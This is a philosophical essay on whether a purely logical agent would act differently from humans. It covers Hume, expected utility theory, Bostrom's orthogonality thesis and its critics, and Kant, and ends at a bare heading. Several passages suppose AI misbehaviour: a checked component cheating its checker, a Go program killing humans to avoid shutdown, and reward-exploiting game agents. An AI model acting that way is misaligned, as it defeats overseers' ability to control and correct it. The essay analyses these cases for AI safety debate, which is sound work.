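# Would a purely logical agent act differently from humans?

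## What a purely logical agent is, and what logic leaves open

A purely logical agent is an imagined agent that reasons without error or emotion. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers use versions of it as a benchmark for people, whose choices depend on feelings and values as well as reasoning. The definition covers how the agent reasons but not what it wants, so anyone predicting its choices must also specify its goals.

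Whether such an agent would act differently from a person is disputed. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the name "orthogonality thesis" for the view that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Moral rationalists hold instead that reason alone can show an agent what it morally ought to do, so a perfect reasoner would arrive at some goals unaided. Others argue that people need emotion to decide well. If they do, an emotionless reasoner might choose rather badly.

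### Three meanings of "logical"

Some of the disagreement comes from different senses of the word "logic". In the strictest sense, logic is valid deduction. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "Everyone on this ward has measles, Ana is on this ward, so Ana has measles" is valid even if nobody on the ward has measles.

In everyday speech, "logical" more often means instrumentally rational, that is, skilled at choosing means that serve the goals one already has. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* gives the example of someone who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that this requires getting on a bike now, but does not intend to get on the bike. An observer can tell that this combination is incoherent without knowing whether the shopping trip is a good idea. The same is true of much worse goals. In another of their examples,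 Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver, but does not intend to use one. Jo could become coherent either by intending to use the cleaver or by giving up the plan to kill Jay. On a widely discussed reading, the instrumental principle does not favor either option.

In a more demanding sense, a logical agent responds to all the reasons there are. Someone who bets their life savings on a horse race may be perfectly coherent, but most people would still call the bet irrational because the reasons against it are so strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the more extreme example of a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. Pressing the button is coherent, and if reasons come from desires, he even ought to press it.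 But if some ends are worth pursuing and others are not, regardless of what anyone desires, then presumably he ought not to.

This demanding sense also conflates reasoning with knowledge. Kiesewetter and Worsnip discuss Lois, who has a piece of fish in front of her that contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but Lois doesn't know about it, and it seems wrong to call her irrational if she eats. Defenders of the demanding sense usually reply that rationality requires an agent to respond only to the reasons its evidence makes available.

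A comparison with humans should assume that the purely logical agent is capable of deduction and instrumentally rational, but leave open whether it responds to reasons. Assuming that it does would settle by definition whether reason supplies goals, which moral rationalists and their opponents disagree about.

### Why deduction alone moves nobody to act

*Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), contains the classic statement of what deduction cannot do. Hume noticed that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case and then switch, without saying so, to statements about what ought to be. He argued that "ought" expresses a new relation, so these writers need to explain how it could follow from statements that do not contain it.

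"This drug will stop your infection" does not entail "you ought to take this drug". The argument becomes valid if we add the premise "you ought to do whatever will stop your infection", but that premise already contains an "ought". Deducing it would require another premise that contains an "ought".

Hume illustrated this with an oak that drops a seed, which grows into a sapling that overtops and destroys the parent tree. The relations are the same as when a child murders a parent, because one thing brings another into existence and the second destroys the first. Yet nobody thinks the sapling is wicked. Hume concluded that reason, which only compares ideas and establishes facts, cannot detect the wickedness of the murder. The obvious objection is that the child chose to kill and the sapling did not. Hume replied that a choice is merely a different cause of the same relations. That seems too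 quick, since whether somebody chose is a fact that reason can discover. But a rationalist who relies on that fact still has to derive an "ought" from it.

The is-ought gap only rules out deducing moral conclusions from purely factual premises. Reason might still reach moral conclusions in some other way. The gap is also distinct from Hume's theory of motivation, which holds that reason alone can never produce an action.

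Even an agent with all the right premises needs something more, as Lewis Carroll showed in a short comic dialogue of 1895. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts two statements from a proof by Euclid:

- (A) If two things each equal a third thing, they also equal each other.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal a third thing.

The conclusion is (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force it to accept Z by logic. Achilles asks it to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and has Achilles write it down, but still does not accept Z. Achilles then asks for (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the Tortoise grants that too. When Achilles protests that "Logic would take you by the throat" if it still refused Z, the Tortoise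 has him write down a further conditional, (E). Months later they have recorded a thousand and one steps, with several million to go.

Carroll's dialogue drew no replies in his lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, though philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic. The natural lesson is that drawing an inference is something a reasoner does. No extra premise can replace that act, because the reasoner would still have to draw an inference from the extra premise.

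Carroll's puzzle is about belief, and action adds a further step. In *Practical Reason*, Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) use the example of someone who intends to go shopping on Wednesday. People should revise a belief when they find that it doesn't match the facts, but someone who finds that they haven't gone shopping yet should keep the intention and go. Deduction produces more beliefs, and a person can believe they should do something without doing it, as when someone judges that they should get back to work on a conference paper but reads a mystery novel for another hour. Some philosophers think that reasoning can end directly in an intention or even an action. If they are right, practical reasoning involves more than deduction.

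The principle "Take the necessary means to your ends" is not a theorem of logic. Wallace and Kiesewetter point out that it is a norm, supposed to bind agents whether or not they want to comply. This is a problem for the popular view that pursuing one's goals efficiently is plain logic and everything else is sentiment. Anyone who rejects objective norms because they don't fit with science will struggle to explain why they accept this one.

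### Goals, values and emotions

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to a final goal. Survival, for example, can be either. Most people seem to want to stay alive partly for its own sake. Bostrom observes that a designer could build an artificial agent that places no final value on its own survival, but that under many conditions such an agent would still try to survive because it could then do more to achieve its final goals.

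Values are lasting standards by which an agent ranks outcomes or actions. In Schwartz's (2022) account, which is widely used in psychology and survey research, values refer to desirable goals and hold across situations. Someone who values honesty, for example, values it at work, in sport and among friends. Schwartz also ties values closely to feeling. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives the example that people who prize independence become aroused when something threatens it and despair when they cannot protect it.

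An emotion is a short-lived reaction, such as fear or anger, that shifts attention, bodily state and readiness to act. Fear is appropriate when a danger is real and imminent, and misplaced when its object is known to be harmless. People can therefore criticise one another's fears as they criticise beliefs, so emotions are not simply the opposite of reason, although hardly anyone arrives at a fear by deliberating.

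On these definitions, an agent can therefore lack emotions and still want things. Wanting an outcome, in the minimal sense that decision theory requires, means ranking it above others and choosing accordingly.

### Expected utility

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, turns instrumental rationality into arithmetic. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

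EU(action) = p₁ × u(outcome₁) + p₂ × u(outcome₂) + … + pₙ × u(outcomeₙ)

The theory tells an agent to choose an action for which this sum is highest. It is not obvious why anyone should obey. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known answer in 1944, by starting from preferences alone and asking what conditions they must meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four axioms:

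- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, there is some gamble between A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, this does not reverse when each is combined with the same chance of some third outcome.

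The usual argument for transitive preferences is that an agent without them can be exploited for money. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. If it starts with A, it will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. It now has A again but less money, so it is worse off by its own standards.

Some people doubt the other axioms. Completeness requires an agent to be able to compare any two options, but it is unclear whether a rational agent must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Continuity implies that some chance of death is small enough to accept for ten dollars. Many people deny this, though they would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death. People also often violate independence in experiments without seeming foolish.

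Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function. The function's zero and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales. Thoma stresses in *Decision Theory* that an action can be rational by this standard even if the agent never used the theory to choose it.

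A patient can choose between two treatments. Treatment A gives 6 years of life for certain. Treatment B gives 14 years or none, at even odds. One agent values every year equally, so its utility is the number of years. Another values each extra year less than the one before, and its utility is the square root of the number of years.

| Utility function | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B | Choice |
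|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 6 | 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 0 = 7 | B |
| Square root of years | √6 ≈ 2.45 | 0.5 × √14 + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 1.87 | A |

The two agents agree about the odds and the outcomes, and both satisfy all four axioms, so neither has made a mistake that the other could point out. They differ in how likely the 14 years would have to be for the gamble to be as good as 6 certain years. The agent that counts years equally needs a chance of about 43%, and the square-root agent needs about 65%. Treatment B offers 50%, which is enough for the first agent but not for the second.

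The agent chooses A because its utility function flattens out, not because it is afraid. A frightened person might choose A too, so an onlooker could not tell from the choice alone which kind of agent had made it.

Expected utility theory, in Thoma's words, makes no "prescriptions on the specific content of an agent's ends". It rules out certain combinations of preferences, but an agent can sometimes avoid even that constraint. An agent accused of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A can reply that "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" are different outcomes, so its preferences are not circular. The philosopher John Broome responds that it would be irrational to care about some differences. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about what is worth caring about, and it does not follow from the four axioms.

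Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of instrumental rationality, but not everyone agrees that it captures all rational preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Some rival theories let a rational agent give more weight to avoiding bad outcomes than expected utility theory allows. If these theories are right, two flawless reasoners could differ in their attitudes to risk as well as in their utility functions.

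### Three comparisons

The cold, calculating machine of popular imagination usually differs from a human in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell how much of its behavior is due to logic. Changing one trait at a time makes the effect of logic easier to identify.

An agent with human values but no reasoning errors would want what people want and pursue it without mistakes. Hume gives the example of a person who sees a fruit from a distance and wrongly expects it to taste good, then picks a method of reaching it that will not work. The first error is about the object and the second is about the means, and Hume held that reason can correct no other kind. But good reasoning removes only the errors that the agent's evidence could expose, so a perfect reasoner could still be wrong about a fruit it had never tasted. In practice, it is hard to decide which human departures from the axioms are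 errors.

An agent with human values but no emotions is harder to imagine. If values are as closely tied to feeling as Schwartz maintains, removing the feeling might remove some of the values. Hume goes further. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, he held that purely rational beings without feelings could not even understand the difference between virtue and vice. The definition of a value as a lasting standard for ranking outcomes does not require feeling, since an agent might still rank outcomes without reacting emotionally to them. Whether people can do this is partly an empirical question, and patients with brain damage provide some evidence.

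An agent with different final goals need not differ from people in reasoning or emotion. The two agents choosing between treatments differ only in how much they value an extra year of life, and that is enough to make one choose a certain 6 years and the other a treatment with a 50% chance of death. Goals could differ much more than that. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI system whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

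## The view that intelligence can serve any goal

Hume and Bostrom both give reasons to doubt the natural thought that a sand-counting agent clever enough to do its job well would notice that the job was not worth doing. Hume's claim is about reason in general, and Bostrom's is a narrower one about intelligence.

### Hume on reason and the passions

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, an earlier section of the *Treatise*, Hume tried to prove that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can never oppose a passion. Mathematical reasoning concerns relations between ideas, and nobody acts on a sum for its own sake. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know how much money will settle it. People learn what leads to what by reasoning about causes, but they take no interest in that unless they already care about the cause or the effect. The impulse to act comes from a desire,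 and reasoning only directs it.

Hume inferred that reason cannot restrain a desire, because only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse, and reason cannot supply one. On his view, what people call a struggle between reason and passion must therefore be a struggle between two passions. This is why he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason for him to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, to accept total ruin to spare a stranger some slight unease, or to choose a lesser good over one he admits is greater. In his view, we can fault such a person's reasoning only if they are wrong about the object of their desire or the means to it. This makes Hume more permissive than decision theory, which rules out circular preferences. Someone can have such preferences without believing anything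 false, so Hume has no obvious objection to them.

One of Hume's supporting arguments is poor. He held that a passion represents nothing, so being angry refers to no other object, just as being thirsty or over five feet tall doesn't. But people are angry at someone about something. Hume could have relied on the more modest point that a desire does not describe the world, so no fact can make it false.

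Hume's "passion" covers more than emotion. It includes calm desires such as benevolence, love of life and kindness to children, which disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for reason. On his account, a cool-headed person acts on these desires. A purely logical agent could have no emotions and still have passions in this sense, but with no passions it would do nothing.

### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

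Bostrom states the thesis this way: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". "Orthogonal" means at right angles. If one axis of a graph shows how intelligent an agent is and the other shows what it ultimately wants, an agent could in principle exist at more or less any point on the graph.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, which includes prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than this. Derek Parfit, for example, thought it irrational to be indifferent to one's own pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom takes no side, since someone with that indifference could still be a superb planner.

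The words "more or less" cover a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for very complex motives. An agent may only count as having a goal if the goal is connected to the way it makes decisions, and that connection takes some processing power. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Hume's theory of motivation would support the thesis by blocking an obvious objection. Perhaps a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe that killing is wrong, and perhaps this belief would by itself make the agent unwilling to kill. If beliefs never motivate without a desire, as Hume thought, the objection fails. Many philosophers reject Hume's theory, however, so Bostrom describes three ways in which the thesis could be true without it:

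- The agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do. It would feel some pull away from killing, but a stronger pull towards its goal.
- High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. An agent could be brilliant at engineering and strategy and never form the belief that killing is wrong, perhaps because it lacks some faculty that moral understanding requires.
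- A system might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires. A theory about how beliefs motivate people would then not apply to it, and its builders might be able to point it at any goal.

The appeal to alien systems is the weakest argument because it works only if someone could build such a system for any given goal, which is close to what the thesis is supposed to establish. The appeal to overriding desires seems the strongest. People often do things that they believe they should not do and feel bad about, and they do not seem less intelligent while doing them.

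### From an ideal agent to one that people could build

Bostrom argues for the thesis only briefly. Armstrong (2013) defends it at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence*, but concedes that it is false if taken literally. Exceptions include goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as being much less efficient, and goals that are too unwieldy to use. An agent that needed twenty years to check its goal, for example, could not function intelligently. Armstrong therefore defends a restricted thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's intelligence. He needs to argue only for highly intelligent agents, since it is always possible to make an agent stupider.

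Armstrong starts with AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable account of how its surroundings might work, gives more weight to simpler accounts, and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. The same procedure works for any reward signal, so Armstrong can pair it with any measurable goal.

Armstrong calls AIXI the theoretically best agent of its kind, but the later paper *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that its performance depends on the choice of a reference machine, which determines which explanations count as simple. AIXI's intelligence score can come arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with a different reference machine. This damages Armstrong's argument less than it seems to, because the problem is in the agent's starting beliefs, not its goal.

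A more relevant problem is that the original AIXI seeks only reward. An agent rewarded for making paperclips doesn't quite have paperclips as its goal, since getting the reward some other way would serve it equally well. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend the theory to any continuous utility function over the agent's history of actions and observations, and prove that an optimal policy exists for each one. (Continuous roughly means that a long enough stretch of the history determines the utility as closely as one likes.) These functions rank what the agent does and observes, so connecting them to actual paperclips takes further work, which Armstrong deliberately leaves aside.

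No computer could run AIXI exactly, as Hutter acknowledges in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Armstrong therefore asks what would happen if an AIXI-like agent with some goal G tried to design an AI that could exist in our world and would pursue G. If it succeeded, a real-world agent with that goal would be possible. Anyone who thinks no such agent is possible has to say that the AIXI-like agent would fail, however much intelligence and time it had. They also have to say that a wealthy human society, highly motivated to achieve G, could not do so, because the society would itself be an intelligent system pursuing G. They would therefore have to find a goal that people could not pursue competently even if their lives depended on it.

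We know that organised groups of people can pursue very strange projects quite well. This is more persuasive than the story about the super-agent, which more or less assumes that the design task has a solution.

Armstrong then considers AI systems of about human ability that people could build. If designers could write a utility function directly into the system, the thesis would be trivially true, so he assumes they can't. Human goals already vary enormously, and his examples include those of religious saints, serial killers, firefighters, conceptual artists and self-cannibals. If people can build human-level AI at all, he thinks they could probably give it any goal that a human has ever had.

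Armstrong then combines two components in one system. One checks whether the system is achieving G and punishes or erases the other if it is not. The other is as capable as a human and wants above all to survive. The arrangement resembles a person working at gunpoint, who is no less able because of the gun. But the capable component pursues G only to survive, so it would cheat if it could fool the checker. Armstrong answers that a humanlike component would quickly adopt the imposed goal as its own, which may be true of some people but is a guess about machines.

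Superhuman AI is the hardest case, because making a system more intelligent might also change its goals. Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail. Under "convergence", all superintelligent systems designed by humans would end up with one of a few goals. "Incompleteness" is the weaker claim that some large categories of goals are out of reach. Convergence would have to happen even when the designers knew about it and did everything they could to prevent it, which seems unlikely. Armstrong admits that this argument is weaker against incompleteness.

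He also considers an "Oracle", a superintelligent system that does nothing except answer questions accurately. A human-level agent with goal G could ask the Oracle what each of its options would lead to and choose the one that best served G. Together they would be a superintelligent system with goal G. So anyone who denies the thesis for superhuman AI also has to deny that an Oracle is possible, and it is hard to see why only agents with certain goals should be able to get accurate predictions.

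Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for agents that people could actually build, not to have proved it. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for its results, provides some evidence of a different kind. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, notes that designers can train a system to excel at maximising almost any reward, as long as the reward is not too sparse. Game-playing systems, for example, sometimes find an exploit and become highly skilled at something pointless, such as moving in circles indefinitely to collect points. Dung leaves open whether training with just any reward could produce the full range of abilities that a superintelligence needs.

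### What is possible and what is likely

Bostrom notes that his thesis is about logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal would be easy in practice. It also does not imply that strange goals are probable.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that discussions of the thesis shift from a modest claim about theoretical possibility to a much stronger one, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. Armstrong himself expects a specific team using specific methods to build the first human-level systems, probably aiming for a narrow range of goals. He regards the thesis mainly as a warning to designers that intelligence will not automatically supply good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a similarly limited conclusion, that training a very capable system does not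 guarantee that it will care about human welfare or the moral good.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, quotes both. In the weak form, arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. In the strong form, making an intelligent agent pursue a goal involves no extra difficulty beyond the difficulty of computing the goal itself. Taylor interprets the strong form in terms of program length:

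length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + constant

If the strong form were right, no goal would fit high intelligence more naturally than another goal of the same length. The strong form therefore has implications for what sorts of agents to expect, while the weak form has almost none. Objections to the orthogonality thesis often apply to only one of the two forms.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

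Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think each premise is true on a charitable reading, but that the two readings use "intelligence" in different senses. To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, meaning the full range of human abilities at a higher level. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at reaching a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

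Their objection also matters for a purely logical agent, which people usually imagine thinking about everything, including its own goals. Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with a vastly improved Go program. In the usual stories, the program works out that it cannot win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but never that some things matter more than winning at Go. But a program that can reason about its power supply should also be able to reason about whether Go is worth the trouble, and it seems arbitrary to assume it would have only the first kind of thought.

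They also compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow an order, with a general, who has to keep redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The comparison does not quite support their view, though, because all the general's flexibility serves a goal she keeps, which is winning the war.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the agent can reflect on its goal, but the standard it has for judging that goal is the goal itself. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which is nearly always its current one. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy paperclips unless it adopts the new goal, and promises to maintain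 a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

Häggström addresses the thoughts that the Go program never has by distinguishing between the ability to consider a statement and the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent program could consider whether killing everyone has negative utility. But if "negative utility" means winning fewer games, the statement is false, so the program would reject it, just as it would reject the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Dung adds that a system might give the best available answers to moral questions, and write excellent ethics papers, without caring about doing what it morally ought to do.

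People seem to be a counterexample to this reply, because they appear to revise their final goals. Dung suggests that human final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. This seems strained, since some people starve themselves for a cause. Dung also suggests that intelligence and final goals may be independent in AI systems but not in humans. This is more plausible, but it gives some support to Müller and Cannon, because one could presumably build a system that resembled humans in this respect.

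Häggström acknowledges that his argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal. That assumption would fail if, as some moral rationalists think, there were moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey. If there are no such truths, Müller and Cannon have shown that a general intelligence could question its goals, which gives some reason to expect that a humanlike one would. But they have not shown that every general intelligence must give up a bad goal, and the weak form of the thesis requires only that some would not.

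### Taylor's obliqueness argument

Taylor mainly argues against the strong form. She also rejects what she calls the diagonality thesis, that final goals converge to a point as intelligence increases. She thinks intelligence and goals are "oblique", meaning that agents' values tend to change as the agents become more intelligent, but do not all become the same.

One of her arguments is that the structure of an agent's preferences is related to its intelligence. No agent can calculate expected utilities perfectly in a complex environment, so real agents have to take shortcuts. Unintelligent agents tend to have preferences that violate the axioms of decision theory, while more intelligent ones are under pressure to become coherent, because incoherent agents lose money.

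Another argument is that observers cannot cleanly separate beliefs from values. Imagine two farmers deciding how to prepare for the year. One thinks that a flood has a 1/2 chance and cares equally about results in flood years and dry years. The other thinks the chance is 2/3 but cares half as much about results in flood years. Write F and D for the utility that the first farmer assigns to a plan's result in a flood year and in a dry year:

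- First farmer: 1/2 × F + 1/2 × D
- Second farmer: 2/3 × F/2 + 1/3 × D = 1/3 × F + 1/3 × D

The second total is always two-thirds of the first, so the farmers rank every plan in the same order. Nobody could tell from their choices which of them was more worried about floods and which cared more about what floods do. Taylor infers that if intelligence changes beliefs, it probably also changes whatever plays the role of values. She rightly considers this weaker than the argument from limited computing, because a designer who could inspect how the farmers made their choices might still find the difference.

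Taylor's most interesting argument is that an agent's goal may rely on a concept the agent later rejects. Suppose an eighteenth-century chemist builds an agent to minimise the release of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. A sufficiently intelligent agent will discover that phlogiston doesn't exist, and then it cannot continue as before. It could conclude that it has nothing to do, or it could minimise fires or something else that phlogiston was supposed to explain. Taylor thinks this problem is general and that known methods of translating old goals into new concepts are unsatisfactory. Even "paperclip" may be a natural category only for minds at about the human level.

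She adds that people who think more about ethics and decision theory tend to change their values in similar ways, such as becoming less averse to risk in small bets. This is weaker evidence, because people who enjoy these subjects may have been unusual to begin with.

The best reply is that none of this moves agents towards any particular goal. The axioms limit how preferences fit together but not what they are about, so a coherent agent can maximise paperclips or protect forests. Better physics can show that phlogiston does not exist, but it does not determine what an agent should care about instead. Taylor largely agrees, which is why she rejects diagonality. In a comment on Taylor's essay, the researcher Wei Dai points out that unless all superintelligent systems end up with the same values, ensuring they have suitable ones is as important as ever.

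The strong form is harder to defend. If some goals become awkward to express as an agent learns more, then giving those goals to a highly intelligent agent is more difficult. *Orthogonality is expensive* argues that a fully general system, whose intelligence works equally well for any goal, needs prohibitively more resources than one that specialises in recurring patterns. Taylor roughly guesses that intelligence and values are only "3 degrees off", almost diagonal, although she admits it is unclear what question this answers. Her arguments support some connection between intelligence and values, but do not show that it is nearly that close.

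### The argument from evolved values

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that real intelligence needs values to work at all. Animals that ate poison tended to die, so evolution favored those that disliked bitter tastes. Many such mechanisms accumulated, and together they filter for relevance, selecting what an organism notices, learns and does. Knowledge and values therefore evolved together in living things.

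Heylighen argues that an agent without filters faces the frame problem, meaning that it cannot examine everything that might matter. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has some 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, and no computer could check every possibility in either case. Language models avoid this problem by learning from human writing which continuations are plausible, and they absorb human values and knowledge in the process. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. A model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would never propose using human flesh as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

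The numbers show that an intelligent agent needs some way of ignoring most possibilities, but not that it needs human values, or many values. Chess and Go programs already play at a superhuman level with winning as their only goal. They avoid examining every sequence by learning which moves are promising. Heylighen would reply that such shortcuts work only in narrow domains. But even outside those domains, what counts as relevant depends on what an agent is trying to do. A paperclip maximiser would need a very good sense of what matters for making paperclips, and it could acquire one without caring about anything else.

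The variety of human goals is also a problem for the argument. Evolution shaped the brains of the saints and serial killers on Armstrong's list for survival and reproduction, yet their goals differ enormously. A shared evolutionary history may explain why nearly everyone dislikes pain and bitter food, but it evidently allows people to live for very different things.

Heylighen holds that language models get their goals from users' prompts, so the same model can serve many different goals. This is fairly close to what one would expect from the orthogonality thesis. He also accepts that users can sometimes get around developers' restrictions, and developers can retrain a model towards, say, a chosen attitude to risk. But he does show that a model trained on human writing probably starts out with something like human standards, so a randomly chosen goal is a bad guess about what it will do.

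### The version that survives

The weak form, with Armstrong's restrictions, holds up well against these objections. Very intelligent agents could have an enormous range of final goals, including goals that people would find pointless or terrible. The strong form does not hold up well, because some combinations of intelligence and goals are harder to produce than others, and learning can change a goal as well as the means of achieving it.

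Häggström credits Armstrong with suggesting that we treat an agent's changing goals as a path and ask where such paths could end. On the orthogonality thesis, nearly any goal is a possible endpoint. If reason dictates a single morality and always motivates agents to follow it, there may be only one. The number could also be somewhere in between, in which case an agent's starting goals would influence its final goals without fully determining them. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay sympathetic to Taylor, concedes that many strange minds are possible but objects to the assumption that a stupid goal would remain stable while its owner reflected on it without limit. Nobody has observed an agent reflecting in that way, so it is hard to be confident either way.

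The surviving version implies that we can infer very little about what a purely logical agent wants from its perfect reasoning, although many different final goals would give it similar instrumental ones. The agent's origins are a better guide. An agent that evolution produced would probably fear injury, and one that learned from human writing would probably share some human standards. The sand-counter is possible, but someone would have to build it, either on purpose or through a serious mistake while building something else.

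## The view that reason itself sets some goals

Moral rationalists can accept that somebody could build the sand-counter, but they deny that it would be a perfect reasoner. If they are right, a purely logical agent would behave better than people do, rather than more coldly.

### Kant and the false promise

The classic argument comes from the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*. Kant calls commands that depend on what someone wants "hypothetical imperatives". In Kant's view, a doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's instructions for killing one can be equally good as instructions. Either person can escape them by giving up the goal, just as Jo could avoid needing a cleaver by not killing Jay. A categorical imperative would apply whatever the agent wanted, so the agent could not escape it by giving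 up a goal.

Kant thought the mere idea of a categorical imperative was enough to work out what it must command. It cannot mention a particular goal, because then it would apply only to agents who had that goal. All that remains is the general form of a law, which is that it holds for everyone. So the imperative can only require agents to act on principles that they could at the same time will everyone to act on. Kant called the principle a person actually acts on a "maxim".

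One of Kant's examples is a man who needs money. The man knows that he cannot repay a loan, and that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to. His maxim is that whenever he is short of money he will borrow some and promise to repay it, although he knows he never will. To test this maxim, Kant imagines everyone acting on it as reliably as if it were a law of nature. Nobody would then believe such promises, so the man could not use one to get a loan. His plan works only because most people do not act this way, so he cannot will that everyone adopt his maxim while also willing to get money by it.

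Kant thinks the man is at fault because he relies on everyone else to follow a rule and makes an exception for himself. He thinks people generally do this when they act wrongly. They want the law to stand, but they exempt themselves from it, or do so just this once. Kant is not predicting that one lie will destroy the practice of promising, and he allows that the lie might suit the man's interests for the rest of his life.

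A borrower might try a narrower maxim, such as making false promises only on the third of March and only to lenders with red hair. Everyone could act on that maxim without doing much harm to the practice of promising. A Kantian can reply that this isn't the borrower's actual maxim, because the date and the lender's hair color aren't his reasons for making the promise. That reply answers most human excuses, but it is less clear what to say about an agent that really did act on a principle that specific.

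Kant also gives the example of a prosperous man who decides never to help anyone. Kant admits that the human race could survive if everyone did this, but he argues that the man still cannot will it, because he will sometimes need help himself. This argument is weaker for a purely logical agent, which might never need help from anyone. Kant has a better argument for such an agent in another version of the imperative, which requires everyone to treat rational beings as ends in themselves and never merely as means. He infers that each of us should, as far as possible, make other people's ends our own. If Kant is right, even an agent with no passions would have many goals to pursue, whereas Hume would have expected it to do nothing.

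### The holy will

People feel morality as an "ought" because they also have inclinations, desires that depend on sensation and often conflict with what reason requires. Kant contrasts people with a "holy will", which by its nature always wills what reason requires. For such a being, he writes, "*ought* is here out of place". A holy will in the borrower's position would feel no temptation to lie.

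If Kant is right, a purely logical agent would come close to this, since it would have no greed or fear of disgrace to overcome. Lacking emotion would not be enough, because the sand-counter lacks it too. The agent would also have to recognize through reason that it has obligations to people but no special reason to count sand. It would then keep promises even against its own interests and help people it had no fondness for. Kant went further and held that every rational being must wish to be entirely free of inclinations. That seems too strong, since inclinations include wanting to play with one's children.

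Kant admits that none of this proves that a categorical imperative exists. Examples of good behavior cannot prove it either, because someone who keeps a promise may secretly be afraid of getting caught. The argument also has a gap, because even if every agent must act on some principle, that principle could be "do whatever I want most at the moment" or "do whatever is best for me over my whole life". It takes a further argument to show that a rational agent's principle must take everyone into account.

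### Korsgaard's argument from action

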